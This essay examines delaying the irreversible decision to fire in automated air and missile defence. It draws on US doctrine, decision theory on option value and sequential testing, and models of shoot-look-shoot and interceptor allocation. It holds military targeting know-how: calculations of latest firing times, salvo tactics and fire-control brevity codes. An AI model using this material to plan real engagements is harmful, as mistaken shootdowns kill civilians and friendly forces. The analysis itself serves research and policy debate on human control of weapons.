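# Delaying the irreversible decision to fire in automated air and missile defence

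## How an air-defence engagement unfolds and where it becomes irreversible

Air and missile defence means finding the aircraft, drones and missiles that threaten a place or a force, and destroying them before they do harm. A modern system combines radars, computers, launchers and a crew. Its usual weapon is the interceptor, a guided missile launched from land or a ship at the target. An engagement is the whole sequence from detecting an object to firing on it and seeing the result. Computers do much of the work because targets arrive fast and sometimes in numbers no crew could handle by hand. In Patriot, a US Army surface-to-air missile system, computers can do nearly all of it, including the firing.

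A crew can undo almost everything in an engagement until the interceptor leaves its launcher. One proposal for reducing mistaken shootdowns is therefore to have the system do all the reversible work as early as it can, but to delay the decision to fire until close to the last moment at which a launch would still succeed. This leaves as much time as possible for signs of a mistaken identification to appear. The idea has no single founding text, and no published field trial has tested it. The later sections instead examine, in turn, the theory of waiting before an irreversible act, mathematical models of missile defence, investigations of past shootdowns, experiments on people who must decide whether to fire, and existing and proposed rules.

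### From a radar return to a ready launcher

Suppose a radar at an airfield picks up something 60 kilometres out, heading for the field at 250 metres per second, roughly the speed of an airliner. (All figures in this example are invented.) At first there is only a radar return, energy that has bounced off something. Software or an operator has to evaluate such returns before the system opens a track, its running record of one object. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US military's joint doctrine on the subject, describes a track as "a digital representation of an object". That representation may show the wrong height or speed, merge two aircraft into one, or correspond to nothing in the sky. A track is easy to remove, and US crews have a radio call for doing so, "drop", listed in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), the current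 list of short calls that the US services share.

The system then has to determine what the object is and whose it is. Classification sorts it by kind (aircraft, drone, cruise missile or ballistic missile), and a computer can do most of this from speed, height and path. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define identification as "determining the friendly or hostile character of an unknown detected contact". They also call the resulting label a "classification", so the two terms tend to overlap in American texts.

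Direct evidence of an aircraft's identity includes its transponder's answer to a coded radio query (identification friend or foe, or IFF), where it came from, and another pilot's sighting of it. Its behaviour is also evidence. An aircraft that keeps to the agreed corridors, heights and times counts as friendly, and one that strays may count as hostile. On Patriot batteries and on ships with the Aegis combat system, the computer can assign the identity automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that automatic identification saves work and time in a crowded sky, but warn that it can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or an enemy aircraft passing as friendly.

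Whoever has the authority can still change a wrong identity. In practice, this is harder than correcting a bad track, because units are supposed to share identities as fast as they can, and not everyone on the network necessarily sees the same identification data. A correction has to reach every screen that showed the error and everyone who has begun to act on it.

Meanwhile the system can pair the track with a battery, work out an intercept and bring a launcher to readiness, with a person or a computer doing each step. In radio code, "cover" orders a surface-to-air unit to assign weapons to the track, or to take up a posture from which it could engage if required. The unit replies "affirm", with the name of its weapon, if it is prepared to engage, or "watching" if the target is still out of range. "Skip it" orders the unit to leave the track alone.

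All of this preparation is reversible, but a launcher covering one track may be unavailable for another. Preparation can also alert the pilot, since many military aircraft carry a receiver that warns when a radar locks on. An enemy pilot may respond by turning away or firing at the radar. A friendly pilot may protest by radioing "buddy spike", the call fighter crews use when a friendly radar has locked onto them. Early preparation can therefore sometimes reveal a mistake, provided the battery hears the call. An airliner has no such receiver, so its crew won't know to object.

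### Launch, flight and intercept

The fire decision, whether a person or a machine makes it, releases the interceptor and leaves the defender with one fewer missile for later threats. The target is still unharmed while the interceptor is in flight, and during that time some systems let the crew abort by ordering the missile to destroy itself or break off before impact.

Whether a crew can abort a missile in flight depends on the weapon. A missile guided from the ground by radio can in principle receive an abort order, but a shoulder-fired heat-seeking missile has no link back to the person who fired it. The intercept itself is irreversible, and even a successful abort before that point does not undo the launch. The missile is gone, its debris comes down somewhere, and the people in the other aircraft may have seen it coming.

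The crew has little time to abort after launch, and the later it fires, the less time it has. Say the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second and can reach 40 kilometres. If the crew intercepts the target at that maximum range, the missile flies for 40 seconds. If it waits and intercepts at 10 kilometres, the missile flies for 10. Waiting for better evidence before launch therefore leaves less time to act on evidence that arrives afterwards. The later shot is still better in this example, because the point of no return falls 200 seconds after detection instead of 80, but a defender who relies on the abort as a safeguard loses most of the time available to use it.

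### The latest firing time and the two errors

The latest firing time is the last moment at which a launch can still stop the threat before it does harm. The calculation runs backwards from the harm:

latest firing time = last moment for a useful intercept − interceptor's flight time − launch delay

If the crew has to stop the aircraft 10 kilometres from the airfield, the last useful intercept comes 200 seconds after detection. Allowing 10 seconds for the missile's flight and assuming 5 seconds between the decision and the launch, the latest time to decide to fire is 185 seconds. The earliest decision that would produce an intercept comes at 35 seconds, with the intercept at 40 kilometres. The crew therefore has two and a half minutes in which it could fire but does not yet have to.

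That interval can be very short. A ballistic missile closing at 2,000 metres per second from the same distance would cross the 10-kilometre line after 25 seconds. The latest firing time would then be 10 seconds after detection, which leaves almost no time to delay the decision.

The latest firing time also depends on how far away the aircraft can attack from. If it carries a missile that it can release from 30 kilometres, the crew has to stop it before it gets that close, and the latest firing time moves up from 185 seconds to 85. For this reason the Joint Chiefs of Staff want a layered defence to begin engaging at maximum range, before attacking aircraft can release their weapons. The crew can't work out how long it may wait without some view of what the object is, which is what it is waiting to find out.

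A crew that fires at the last possible moment has no time for a second shot if the first misses. In shoot-look-shoot, the crew fires, observes the result, and fires again only if the threat survives. This requires a first shot well before the latest firing time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise placing ballistic missile defences to allow shoot-look-shoot where possible, partly because it saves interceptors.

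This process can end in two kinds of error. A mistaken engagement is firing on a friendly, civilian or non-existent target. A leak is a hostile object that gets through, because nobody fired or because the interceptor missed. (On the radio, a "leaker" is any airborne threat that has passed through one defensive layer, so a later layer may still catch it.) Reducing the risk of one error tends to increase the risk of the other. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that, against many simultaneous attacks by aircraft and cruise missiles, possibly with weapons of mass destruction, a commander may have to accept weaker identification and more risk of friendly fire to keep a leaker from reaching its target. Delay might reduce mistaken engagements without allowing more leaks, by giving better information time to arrive. Whether it does depends on what information arrives in the extra time and how many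 more leaks the waiting causes.

### What happens if nobody acts

In semi-automatic mode the system prepares the shot but fires only if a person authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The hardware may be identical, but the effect of doing nothing changes. If the crew freezes or is busy with something else in semi-automatic mode, a bomber gets through, but an airliner mistaken for a threat is spared. In automatic mode, the same inaction lets the system shoot down either aircraft.

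In semi-automatic mode, the crew can delay firing by withholding its consent, but it risks waiting too long. In automatic mode, the delay has to be built into the software. If the computer fires as soon as a track meets its criteria, the crew may have only seconds to object. If it holds the shot until the latest firing time, the crew has until then to object.

Patriot offers both modes, and its crew can separately choose automatic or manual identification. A crew can therefore make the decision to fire itself but base it on an identification that no person has checked. This problem is relevant to the two allied aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003.

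The same contrast exists one level up, between headquarters and battery. Under what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call centralised control, a fire unit must ask a higher echelon for permission to engage each track, and it cannot fire without a reply. Under decentralised control, the higher echelon monitors the unit and intervenes only by exception, so the unit can proceed within its standing rules unless told otherwise. Centralised control is normally used against aircraft. A battery that loses all contact with its headquarters operates autonomously, and its commander takes full responsibility under the rules and directives already in force.

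### What doctrine already keeps apart

The US military already separates preparation from firing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish three authorities that a commander can delegate to different levels. Identification authority allows its holder "to assign an identity classification to an unknown contact". Commit authority allows an echelon to "authorize assets to prepare to engage an entity", for example by sending a fighter towards it or telling a battery to track and target it. Engagement authority "permits an engagement decision", meaning a decision whether to use weapons against that particular threat. Commit authority does not imply engagement authority, and even where one unit holds both, the engagement decision remains "separate and unique".

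A senior commander may delegate commit authority to the tactical level but keep engagement authority, so that a junior command does not accidentally escalate a conflict. The level that holds engagement authority depends on the target, and is generally lower when there is less time to decide. Short-range units at the lowest level typically hold it for cruise missiles and drones, and missile batteries hold it for ballistic missiles. A sector commander or higher normally keeps it for enemy aircraft.

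These definitions come from the 2017 edition, and the Joint Chiefs issued a new one on 6 April 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* compares the Air Force's own manual with the new edition. It lists a one-word change, from "attaining" to "achieving", in the definition of combat identification, which is the process of characterising an object well enough to support an engagement decision.

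Radio vocabulary also distinguishes identifying an enemy from being allowed to fire on it. A "bandit" is a positively identified enemy, and the U.S. Marine Corps list adds that the term "does not imply direction or authority to engage". A "hostile" is an enemy that the rules of engagement already allow a crew to fire on. The list warns against confusing this term with the "hostile" identity label used on the data links that carry tracks between units.

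Standing restrictions called weapons control statuses govern what a unit may shoot at in the meantime. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly; under "weapons tight", only at targets it has positively identified as hostile; and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a formal order. A unit may therefore fire at an unidentified track under "weapons free" but, except in self-defence, not under "weapons tight".

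Fire control orders deal with a particular target and, in some cases, with missiles that have already left the launcher. The current wording, from the U.S. Marine Corps list of April 2025, comes to this:

| Order | What the unit must do | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | "fire on a designated target" (as a command or a permission) | Not addressed |
| Cease engagement | "stop tactical action against a specified target" | "will continue to intercept" |
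| Cease fire | "Stop firing, do not open fire"; continue to track | "will continue to intercept" |
| Hold fire | "stop firing on a designated target", as an emergency order | "destroy missiles in flight" |

Under "cease engagement", the sentence that lets missiles in flight continue follows a tag for air-to-air combat. The 2017 doctrine gives the same rule for surface-to-air units and treats "cease engagement" and "cease fire" as a single order. A commander who realises ten seconds after launch that the target is an airliner, and calls "cease fire", has therefore given the wrong order, because the missile will continue. Only "hold fire" is an order to stop a missile already in flight. "Weapons hold" is a standing restriction on new shots and does not affect a missile in the air.

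Even the correct order, "hold fire", may not stop a missile already in flight. In 2017 the Joint Chiefs of Staff required units to prevent missiles in flight from intercepting "if technically possible". The 2025 definition of "hold fire" omits that condition, but units still cannot abort a missile that was designed without that capability.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff give reasons both to wait before firing and to fire early. They want units to take every opportunity "within tactical timelines" to "resolve all track and ID ambiguities" before engaging, which is close to the proposal's reasoning. But they also recommend decentralised control as a way to engage a hostile aircraft or missile as soon as it comes within range, and they say the rules should normally allow units to engage cruise and ballistic missiles immediately on detection. The authorities determine who may fire and the control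 statuses determine at what, but neither specifies how much of the available time a crew should use before firing.

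## The theory of waiting before an act that cannot be undone

US doctrine leaves open how much of the available time a crew should use before it fires. Two bodies of theory address this kind of question. Economists have worked out the value of postponing an irreversible choice while information is still arriving, and statisticians have worked out when someone collecting evidence should stop and decide. In both, the right choice depends on how the disadvantages of waiting compare with the value of what the wait is likely to reveal.

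### Option value

The economic theory began with decisions about land use. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher looked at projects with uncertain environmental costs and permanent effects. Someone who builds on wild land this year cannot restore it next year, whereas waiting a year leaves them free to build and lets them learn more about what the land is worth in each use. Claude Henry described a similar "irreversibility effect" the same year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares building with not building, so it leaves out the value of being able to decide later, which is called option value.

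Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduced the argument to two periods. Let B(1, θ) be the second-period benefit if the land is under development by then, and B(0, θ) the benefit if it is still wild. The symbol θ stands for whatever the decision maker doesn't know today but will know by the start of the second period, and E means the average over its possible values, each weighted by its probability. Then

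option value = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

The first term is the average result for someone who learns θ and then picks the better use. The second is the result for someone who picks whichever use looks better on average and sticks to it. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns θ can always make the choice they would have made without it. It is zero if the same use is best for every value of θ. Fisher points out that the difference doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so a decision maker who cares only about averages still has a reason to keep the choice open.

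Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their simplest case, a firm can pay a sum I for a factory, and the price of the factory's product will rise or fall next period. Fisher gives the value of the opportunity as

F₀ = max{V₀ − I, E[F₁] / (1 + r)}

where V₀ is the expected present value of the factory's revenue if the firm builds now, r is the interest rate, and F₁ is what the opportunity will be worth next period, once the firm knows the price. (F₁ is zero if the firm then decides not to build.) The usual rule is to build whenever V₀ exceeds I. Dixit and Pindyck's rule is stricter, because V₀ − I also has to beat the value of waiting. They compare the opportunity to a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price but no duty to do so. Building uses the option up.

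*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives the example of a project that costs 1 and pays back either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Investing now is worth 1 on average. An investor who waits to learn the payoff will invest only in the good case, gaining 3 half the time, for an average of 1.5 one period later. Waiting is therefore better if a gain next period is worth more than two thirds of the same gain today. A more impatient investor should invest now and accept the risk of losing the 1 invested.

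Traeger's general rule is to act now only if

NPV > QOV + SOV

The net present value (NPV) is the expected gain from acting now compared with never acting. The simple option value (SOV) is the gain from being free to act later, also compared with never acting, assuming nothing new is learned in the meantime. The quasi-option value (QOV) is the further gain from learning something before that later choice. The OECD describes it as "the value of information gained by delaying a decision".

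Fisher argued that Arrow and Fisher's option value and Dixit and Pindyck's were formally the same. Traeger, extending a 2005 correction by Mensink and Requate, shows that they can differ. Arrow and Fisher's is the value of the information to someone who is going to wait anyway. Dixit and Pindyck's is the net gain from having the choice to wait, after subtracting the losses from delay. For a missile crew, the first concerns how useful another identification check would be, and the second concerns whether it is worth waiting for.

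Economists have also questioned how general the irreversibility effect is, mostly for decisions about how much to invest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than people had recognised but fails for a decision maker who strongly prefers an even stream of benefits over time. These complications matter less for a decision to fire because it is all or nothing.

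Whether an automated system waits long enough before an irreversible act depends on how its designers set up the calculation. Option value, the value of being able to decide later, is an expected value, so a program that takes its own later choices into account will include it. If the program compares only firing now with never firing, it will leave option value out and commit too early. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026), an essay on tasks that resist automation, misreads Arrow and Fisher when it cites them to argue that systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early whenever an act is irreversible.

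### Sequential testing

The statistical theory of waiting grew out of an attempt to end weapons tests sooner. During the Second World War, the US Navy compared projectile designs by firing them in pairs, and the standard method fixed the number of firings in advance, for example at 1,000. A Navy captain objected that an experienced ordnance officer would often see much earlier that one design was clearly better. Coleman recounts in the lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* that the economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis couldn't solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

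Wald's answer was to keep observing until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two courses of action. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, measures its strength by the likelihood ratio. Applied to an air-defence track, the ratio after n observations z₁ to zₙ is

likelihood ratio = [f₀(z₁) × … × f₀(zₙ)] / [f₁(z₁) × … × f₁(zₙ)]

where f₀(z) is the probability of observing z if the object is hostile, and f₁(z) the probability of observing it if the object is not. The crew sets an upper and a lower limit. It fires if the ratio reaches the upper limit, stands down if it reaches the lower one, and otherwise looks again.

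If the crew will accept a probability a of judging a harmless object hostile, and a probability b of judging a hostile one harmless, the upper limit is roughly (1 − b)/a and the lower roughly b/(1 − a). With a at 1% and b at 5%, the limits are about 95 and 0.05. A check that is right 90% of the time multiplies the ratio by 9 when the result is "hostile" and divides it by 9 when the result is "harmless". Starting from a ratio of 1, the crew would need three "hostile" results in a row to fire (9 × 9 × 9 = 729) but only two "harmless" results in a row to stand down.

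Three years later Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. This result favours deciding early, because the best procedure for given error rates is the one that ends soonest. A crew that keeps watching after the ratio has crossed its limit is collecting more evidence than its own standard requires.

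The limits can also come directly from costs. Coleman writes the problem as

J(p) = min{(1 − p) × L₀, p × L₁, c + E[J(p′)]}

Here p is the current probability that the track is hostile, L₀ the loss from a mistaken engagement, L₁ the loss from a leak, and c the cost of one more observation. J(p) is the smallest expected loss the crew can achieve from that point on. The three terms inside the brackets are the expected losses from firing, from standing down and from looking again. After an observation z, the probability changes to

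p′ = p × f₀(z) / [p × f₀(z) + (1 − p) × f₁(z)]

The solution is again a pair of thresholds, between which it is best to keep observing. A higher cost per observation narrows this band. In Coleman's simulation, doubling that cost shrank the band from 0.35–0.57 to 0.41–0.54 and reduced the average number of observations from 1.40 to 1.20.

Wald's original problem has no deadline. Adding one makes the thresholds move closer together as time runs out, as *Utility Maximizing Sequential Sensing Over a Finite Horizon* (2017) proves for a decision maker who must either use a resource or discard it. Early on, the decision maker should demand strong evidence because better evidence may still arrive. At the deadline, they must choose whichever option the existing evidence favours.

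### A worked example

The example below applies both theories to a single track, using invented numbers. A mistaken engagement counts as a loss of 200 and a leak as a loss of 100, in arbitrary units. Each shot stops a hostile object with probability 0.8. If the crew fires now, it has time for shoot-look-shoot, which raises the probability of stopping a hostile object to 0.96. If it waits, it gets one more identification check, which is right 90% of the time, but then has time for only one shot.

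Suppose the crew puts the probability that the track is hostile at 0.8. If it fires now, its average loss is

0.8 × 0.04 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 3.2 + 40 = 43.2

Nearly all of this comes from the one chance in five that the object isn't hostile.

If the crew waits, it should fire when the check says "hostile" and stand down when it doesn't. It can then lose in three ways: its single shot misses a real attacker, the check wrongly condemns a harmless object, or the check wrongly clears an attacker. In that order, the average loss is

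0.72 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.02 × 200 + 0.08 × 100 = 14.4 + 4 + 8 = 26.4

Waiting is better by 16.8. It cuts the chance of a mistaken engagement from 20% to 2% but raises the chance of a leak from about 3% to 22%, so the result depends on their costs. If a leak cost more than about 188 instead of 100, firing now would be better.

The gain of 16.8 from waiting is the benefit of the check minus the harm of losing the second shot. Waiting and then firing one shot without the check would lose 56, compared with 43.2 for firing now, so losing the second shot adds 12.8 to the loss. For a crew that is going to wait anyway, the check reduces the loss by 29.6. Traeger's rule also favours waiting. Compared with never firing, firing now reduces the loss by 36.8 (NPV), and waiting reduces it by 53.6 (a SOV of 24 plus a QOV of 29.6).

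When the probability that the track is hostile is 0.98, firing now becomes the better choice. It loses 7.9, while waiting loses 23.6. Even if the check comes back "not hostile", the chance that the track is hostile is still 84%, so the best policy is still to fire. By waiting, the crew would give up its second shot for a check that would not change its decision.

Firing at once and waiting for the check are equally good near 0.88, and above that level the crew should fire without waiting. Once the crew has the result and no more information is coming, it should fire if the level is above 0.71. The thresholds move towards each other, as in the deadline result.

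If early preparation saves enough time for the crew to get the check and still have both shots, waiting at 0.8 loses only 14.9.

| Probability that the track is hostile | Never fire | Fire now | Wait, one shot left | Wait, both shots left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 102 | 24 | 16.8 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 43.2 | 26.4 | 14.9 |
| 0.88 | 88 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 14.4 |
| 0.98 | 98 | 7.9 | 23.6 | 7.9 |

With both shots preserved, waiting is never worse than firing now. At 0.98 the two are equal, because the crew can disregard the check and fire as it would have done anyway. This is Fisher's inequality again: waiting that costs nothing can't hurt, since the decision maker is free to ignore the new information. (Whether real crews use extra time that well is a matter for experiments.)

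In this example, waiting lets more attackers through even when both shots are preserved. At 0.8, the chance of a leak is about 11%, against 3% for firing now, because the check sometimes clears a real attacker. The crew accepts the extra leaks because waiting avoids so many mistaken engagements. Preparation therefore prevents the loss of a shot, but not the leaks caused by the check's errors.

### The conditions under which waiting pays

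Waiting is worthwhile only if information is still arriving. If the check in the example were no better than a coin toss, waiting at 0.8 would lose 56, and the crew would have given up its second shot without learning anything. The check has to be right at least 74% of the time for waiting to break even.

A second check also helps only if it could give a different answer from the first. If an airliner's transponder is broken, repeating the query will get no reply, and waiting longer to do so will help the defence crew little. A sighting by another pilot or a call to air traffic control would provide new evidence, because either can identify the aircraft correctly when its transponder fails.

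The information must also be able to change the decision. This condition fails at 0.98. It also fails below about 0.22, where the crew in the example should hold its fire even if the check returns "hostile". The check is useful only between those extremes, and only if the crew is willing to act on it. A battery whose rules require it to fire whatever the result gains nothing by waiting.

Finally, waiting is useful only if it is still possible to act afterwards. If waiting in the example left no chance to fire, it would lose 80, the same as never firing. The economic models assume this, since a landowner who waits this year can always build next year. In air defence, an attack that gets through may kill people just as irreversibly as a mistaken engagement does, so a crew can't decide whether to fire or wait just by following the general advice to avoid irreversible acts.

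The crew may not know when its ability to act will run out. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) studies sequential testing when the deadline is random. Alaa and van der Schaar (2016), in *Balancing Suspense and Surprise*, go further and let the deadline depend on the very thing the decision maker is trying to find out. One of their examples is a hospital ward, where staff have to predict whether a patient will deteriorate before it happens. Their loss formula comes to this:

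- if the decision comes before the event (T ≤ τ): loss = cost of any error + D × T + S × n
- if the event comes first (T > τ): loss = R + S × n

T is the time of the decision and τ is the time of the event. The penalties are C₁ for failing to predict a real event, C₀ for predicting one that never happens, D for each unit of time the decision is delayed, R for missing the deadline and S for each observation. The number of observations is n.

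If the danger isn't real, the event never comes and there is no deadline. The decision maker therefore has to judge at the same time what the object is and how long is left to decide. An air-defence crew has the same problem when it calculates the latest time it can fire.

In this model, time that passes without an attack is evidence that the contact is not hostile. Suppose the crew starts with a 0.8 probability that it is hostile and estimates that half of all real attackers would have attacked by now. If no attack has come, the probability falls to about 0.67. But the crew must risk an attack to get this evidence. In Alaa and van der Schaar's solution, the decision maker chooses after each observation when to make the next one, weighing what it might reveal against the chance that the event happens first.

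### Why "as late as possible" goes too far

*Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) describes a case in which it is best to wait until the last moment. The test has a fixed deadline and no reward for finishing early. If the measurements follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best test never rejects its starting hypothesis before the deadline, because the next measurement can take any value and so might always reverse the current result. With yes-or-no observations, the best test may reject earlier, though it still tends to reject near the deadline.

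The result depends on every moment before the deadline being as good as any other. This is often untrue in an engagement, because a crew that fires late may have no time for a second shot and little time to abort the first. When delay makes the outcome worse, waiting eventually stops being worthwhile. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, prove this for a decision maker choosing between one option of known value and another whose value it can only estimate. The decision maker must travel to an option to collect the reward, like an animal choosing between feeding places.

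Their argument compares the most that another observation could add with the least that it could cost. Suppose each observation has a random error with standard deviation σ, and the decision maker has made j of them. The next one can improve the expected reward by at most

σ / √(2π × j × (j + 1))

This amount shrinks with every observation, while the cost of waiting for the next one stays the same. Let d be the cost of delay per second, h the number of seconds between observations, and C the most that it can cost to reach the chosen option. Further observations can't be worth the delay once

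σ / √(2π × j × (j + 1)) ≤ d × h − C

The theorem applies only if d × h is larger than C. It subtracts C because the proof uses an assumption chosen to favour waiting, namely that a decision maker who commits now bears the full travel cost and one who waits bears none.

In their numerical example, σ is 0.5, d × h is 0.05 and C is 0.0253, so the right-hand side is 0.0247. The next observation could add as much as 0.141 after one observation, but no more than 0.0235 after eight, which is below this limit. The decision maker can therefore ignore everything after the eighth observation, however much time is left. Eight is an upper bound, and stopping sooner will often be better.

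Wang and colleagues find that delay is often the best policy, especially when the options are hard to tell apart and little is lost by waiting. In one of their simulations, the known option is worth 1. The decision maker commits before the last observation when its estimate for the other option reaches 1.90, but at 1.10 it waits, even though it has time to go and collect the reward. When the estimate is 0.85, so that the known option looks better, it starts moving towards the known option but leaves the final choice until it has seen more. This last pattern resembles the proposal for air defence, in which a battery prepares to engage while the decision to fire stays open.

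Collision avoidance between aircraft offers a precedent for waiting. It can be best to delay the warning until it is clear whether the pilot should climb or descend. An unnecessary climb does far less harm than a missile, however, so the precedent supports the reasoning about timing but is little help in judging the stakes.

The figure of eight observations doesn't apply to a missile battery, because the theorem assumes that every observation is equally informative and that every second of delay does the same harm. An approaching aircraft may become easier to identify as it gets closer, so later observations may be more informative. Wang and colleagues simulate a case of this kind, in which the decision maker sometimes moves towards the option it currently rates lower in order to see it better. The harm from delay also varies in air defence, since a few more seconds may do none until the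 crew loses its second shot, when the harm rises sharply.

Watching one track for longer can also mean watching others less. *Sequential Detection with Mutual Information Stopping Cost* (Krishnamurthy, Bitmead and colleagues, 2011) treats radar scheduling as a stopping problem. A radar tracks several ground vehicles, and the problem is how long it should keep favouring the most important one. Each further measurement has an operating cost, and the positions of the neglected vehicles become less certain. The best policy therefore depends on how uncertain all the tracks are. In a crowded sky, a crew that holds one fire decision open would similarly become less certain about other tracks, an effect the single-track example leaves out.

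The theory therefore supports a weaker rule than "as late as possible". A crew should wait as long as the information it may gain is worth more than what it gives up by waiting. If preparation means the crew loses nothing by waiting, it can hold fire until the latest firing time. If the crew will lose the chance of a second shot in the next few seconds, it has to decide before then whether another check is worth that loss, and it usually isn't when the track is almost certainly hostile.

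### What a halt order needs

A crew that has already decided to fire can still change its mind if the decision takes time to have its effect. A halt order works only if

time to notice the mistake + time to give the order + time to carry it out < interval between the fire decision and the harm

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, examine what happens without such an interval when AI systems act in financial markets. They assume that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, and prove that detecting the harm or trying to reverse it then can't replace preventing it. In a version of the model that follows the system over time, the probability of eventual catastrophe is the same under every policy of monitoring and intervention. Much of this follows directly from the assumption, so the proof gives no reason to think that halt orders are useless in general.

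In air defence, the main question is how long a decision to fire can still be reversed. In the earlier airfield example, the intercept comes 45 seconds after the decision if the crew fires as early as it can, and 15 seconds after the decision if it fires as late as it can. If it takes 12 seconds from the first sign of a mistake until the missile breaks off, the crew can stop the early shot when the sign appears within 33 seconds of the decision, but the late shot only when it appears within 3 seconds. If the missile can't be aborted after launch, the crew can reverse the decision only during the 5 seconds before launch, so a halt that takes 12 seconds would come too late for either shot.

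Delaying the fire decision therefore moves the chance to stop the shot from after the decision to before it. This is usually better, because the missile is still on its launcher. In automatic mode, the crew gets that chance only if the software holds the shot. A crew that needs 12 seconds to react can't stop a computer that decides and launches within a second, even if the console has a button for doing so.

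## What models of missile defence say delay costs

While a defence waits to fire, the target gets closer to whatever it threatens. As that distance shrinks, the defence loses the chance of a second shot, the choice of weapon and the capacity to deal with many targets. Models of missile defence quantify these losses and show which part of a wait does little harm and which part does a lot.

### Second shots

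In the earlier airfield example, the crew can wait until 185 seconds after detection to decide to fire. To leave time for shoot-look-shoot, they must make the first decision earlier. In *Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Williams and Dahlgren (2022) allow 15 seconds to check whether an intercept worked. With the same allowance here, the first missile must reach the aircraft by 170 seconds, so the crew must decide to fire it by 147 seconds.

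Keeping a second shot available therefore leaves about 38 seconds less for identification. A third shot reduces that time by another 47 seconds and a fourth by another 59, because the earlier intercepts happen further out and the interceptor has to fly for longer.

If each shot independently stops the aircraft with probability p, the aircraft survives n shots with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses the earlier figure of 0.8 for p and covers only the case where the aircraft is hostile.

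| Tactic | Latest first decision | Chance of a leak | Interceptors used, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shot | 185 s | 20% | 1 |
| Two shots at once | 185 s | 4% | 2 |
| Shoot-look-shoot | 147 s | 4% | 1.2 |
| Two shots, look, one more (shoot-shoot-look) | 147 s | 0.8% | 2.04 |
| One shot, look, two more | 147 s | 0.8% | 1.4 |
| Up to three single shots, with looks | 100 s | 0.8% | 1.24 |
| Up to four single shots, with looks | 42 s | 0.16% | 1.25 |

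Delay raises the chance of a leak only when the crew misses one of these deadlines. A crew firing single shots can wait from 45 seconds to 95 without raising that chance, because it has three shots throughout. Each missed deadline raises the chance by more than the one before. Missing the deadline at 42 seconds adds less than one percentage point, and missing the one at 147 seconds adds 16.

A crew can make up for lost time by firing more missiles. If it waits until 185 seconds and fires two at once, the chance of a leak is 4%, the same as with shoot-look-shoot, but it always uses two interceptors. Delaying the first shot can therefore mean committing to the second sooner. A crew that fires one missile at 147 seconds can put off the decision about the second, and four times in five it never has to fire it.

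Shoot-look-shoot is mainly a way of saving interceptors. Its early first shot does more harm than good when the target is an airliner mistaken for a bomber. In the "look" step, the crew checks whether the target is still flying, not what it is. A miss gives the crew some time to reconsider, but the first missile misses only one time in five.

In shoot-shoot-look, the crew fires two missiles, observes the result, and fires again only if the target has survived. In this example it looks wasteful, since firing one missile first and two later gives the same protection with fewer interceptors. It makes more sense if attackers can release their own weapons on the way in, because firing two missiles first stops 96% of attackers at the first intercept instead of 80%. Firing two at once also protects against errors in observing the result. If the crew wrongly records one surviving attacker in ten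 as destroyed, the chance of a leak under shoot-look-shoot rises from 4% to 5.6%, and firing two missiles together with no later shot is safer.

Operations researchers have studied such tactics for decades. Glazebrook and Washburn reviewed and extended the work on shoot-look-shoot in 2004, Pryluk and Shima wrote about shoot-shoot-look for an air-defence system in 2016, and Atkinson and Kress considered defence against a sequence of aerial threats in 2025.

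None of this helps if the target is fast enough. The ballistic missile in the earlier example leaves the crew 10 seconds to decide, so they have no time to check whether a first shot has hit and can only take a second by firing both together.

### Many targets at once

A battery can't wait until the latest firing time for every target in a large raid, because it can't launch all its missiles at once. Suppose ten aircraft arrive together and the battery can launch one missile every 5 seconds. The crew can hold the last missile until the 185-second deadline, but they have to start firing 45 seconds earlier, at 140 seconds. To fire two missiles at each aircraft, they have to start at 90 seconds. Against 31 aircraft, the battery would need the whole period in which it can fire just to launch one missile at each.

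The crew can still choose the order in which it fires at tracks. Identification time is limited, as interceptors are, and the crew can save more of it for the doubtful tracks by firing first at those it is surest about.

Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, works out the case in which the defender launches everything in one salvo, with no look between shots. This is the position of a crew that has waited as long as it can. Hong proves that the best plan is to spread the interceptors as evenly as possible. With m interceptors and n targets, where m = nk + r, every target gets k missiles and r of them get one more. When there are at least as many interceptors as targets, the average number of leaks is

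(n − r) × (1 − p)ᵏ + r × (1 − p)ᵏ⁺¹

If the defender spreads 21 interceptors evenly over 10 targets, with a p of 0.8, an average of 0.37 targets get through. If the defender instead assigns each interceptor to a target at random, the average is 1.74, nearly five times as many. The gap stays large when interceptors are scarce. With 18 interceptors against 20 targets and a p of 0.9, even spreading lets 3.8 through on average and random assignment 8.7. Batteries that all hold their fire to the last moment therefore need to settle beforehand which of them takes which target. They can do this early because the assignment is reversible.

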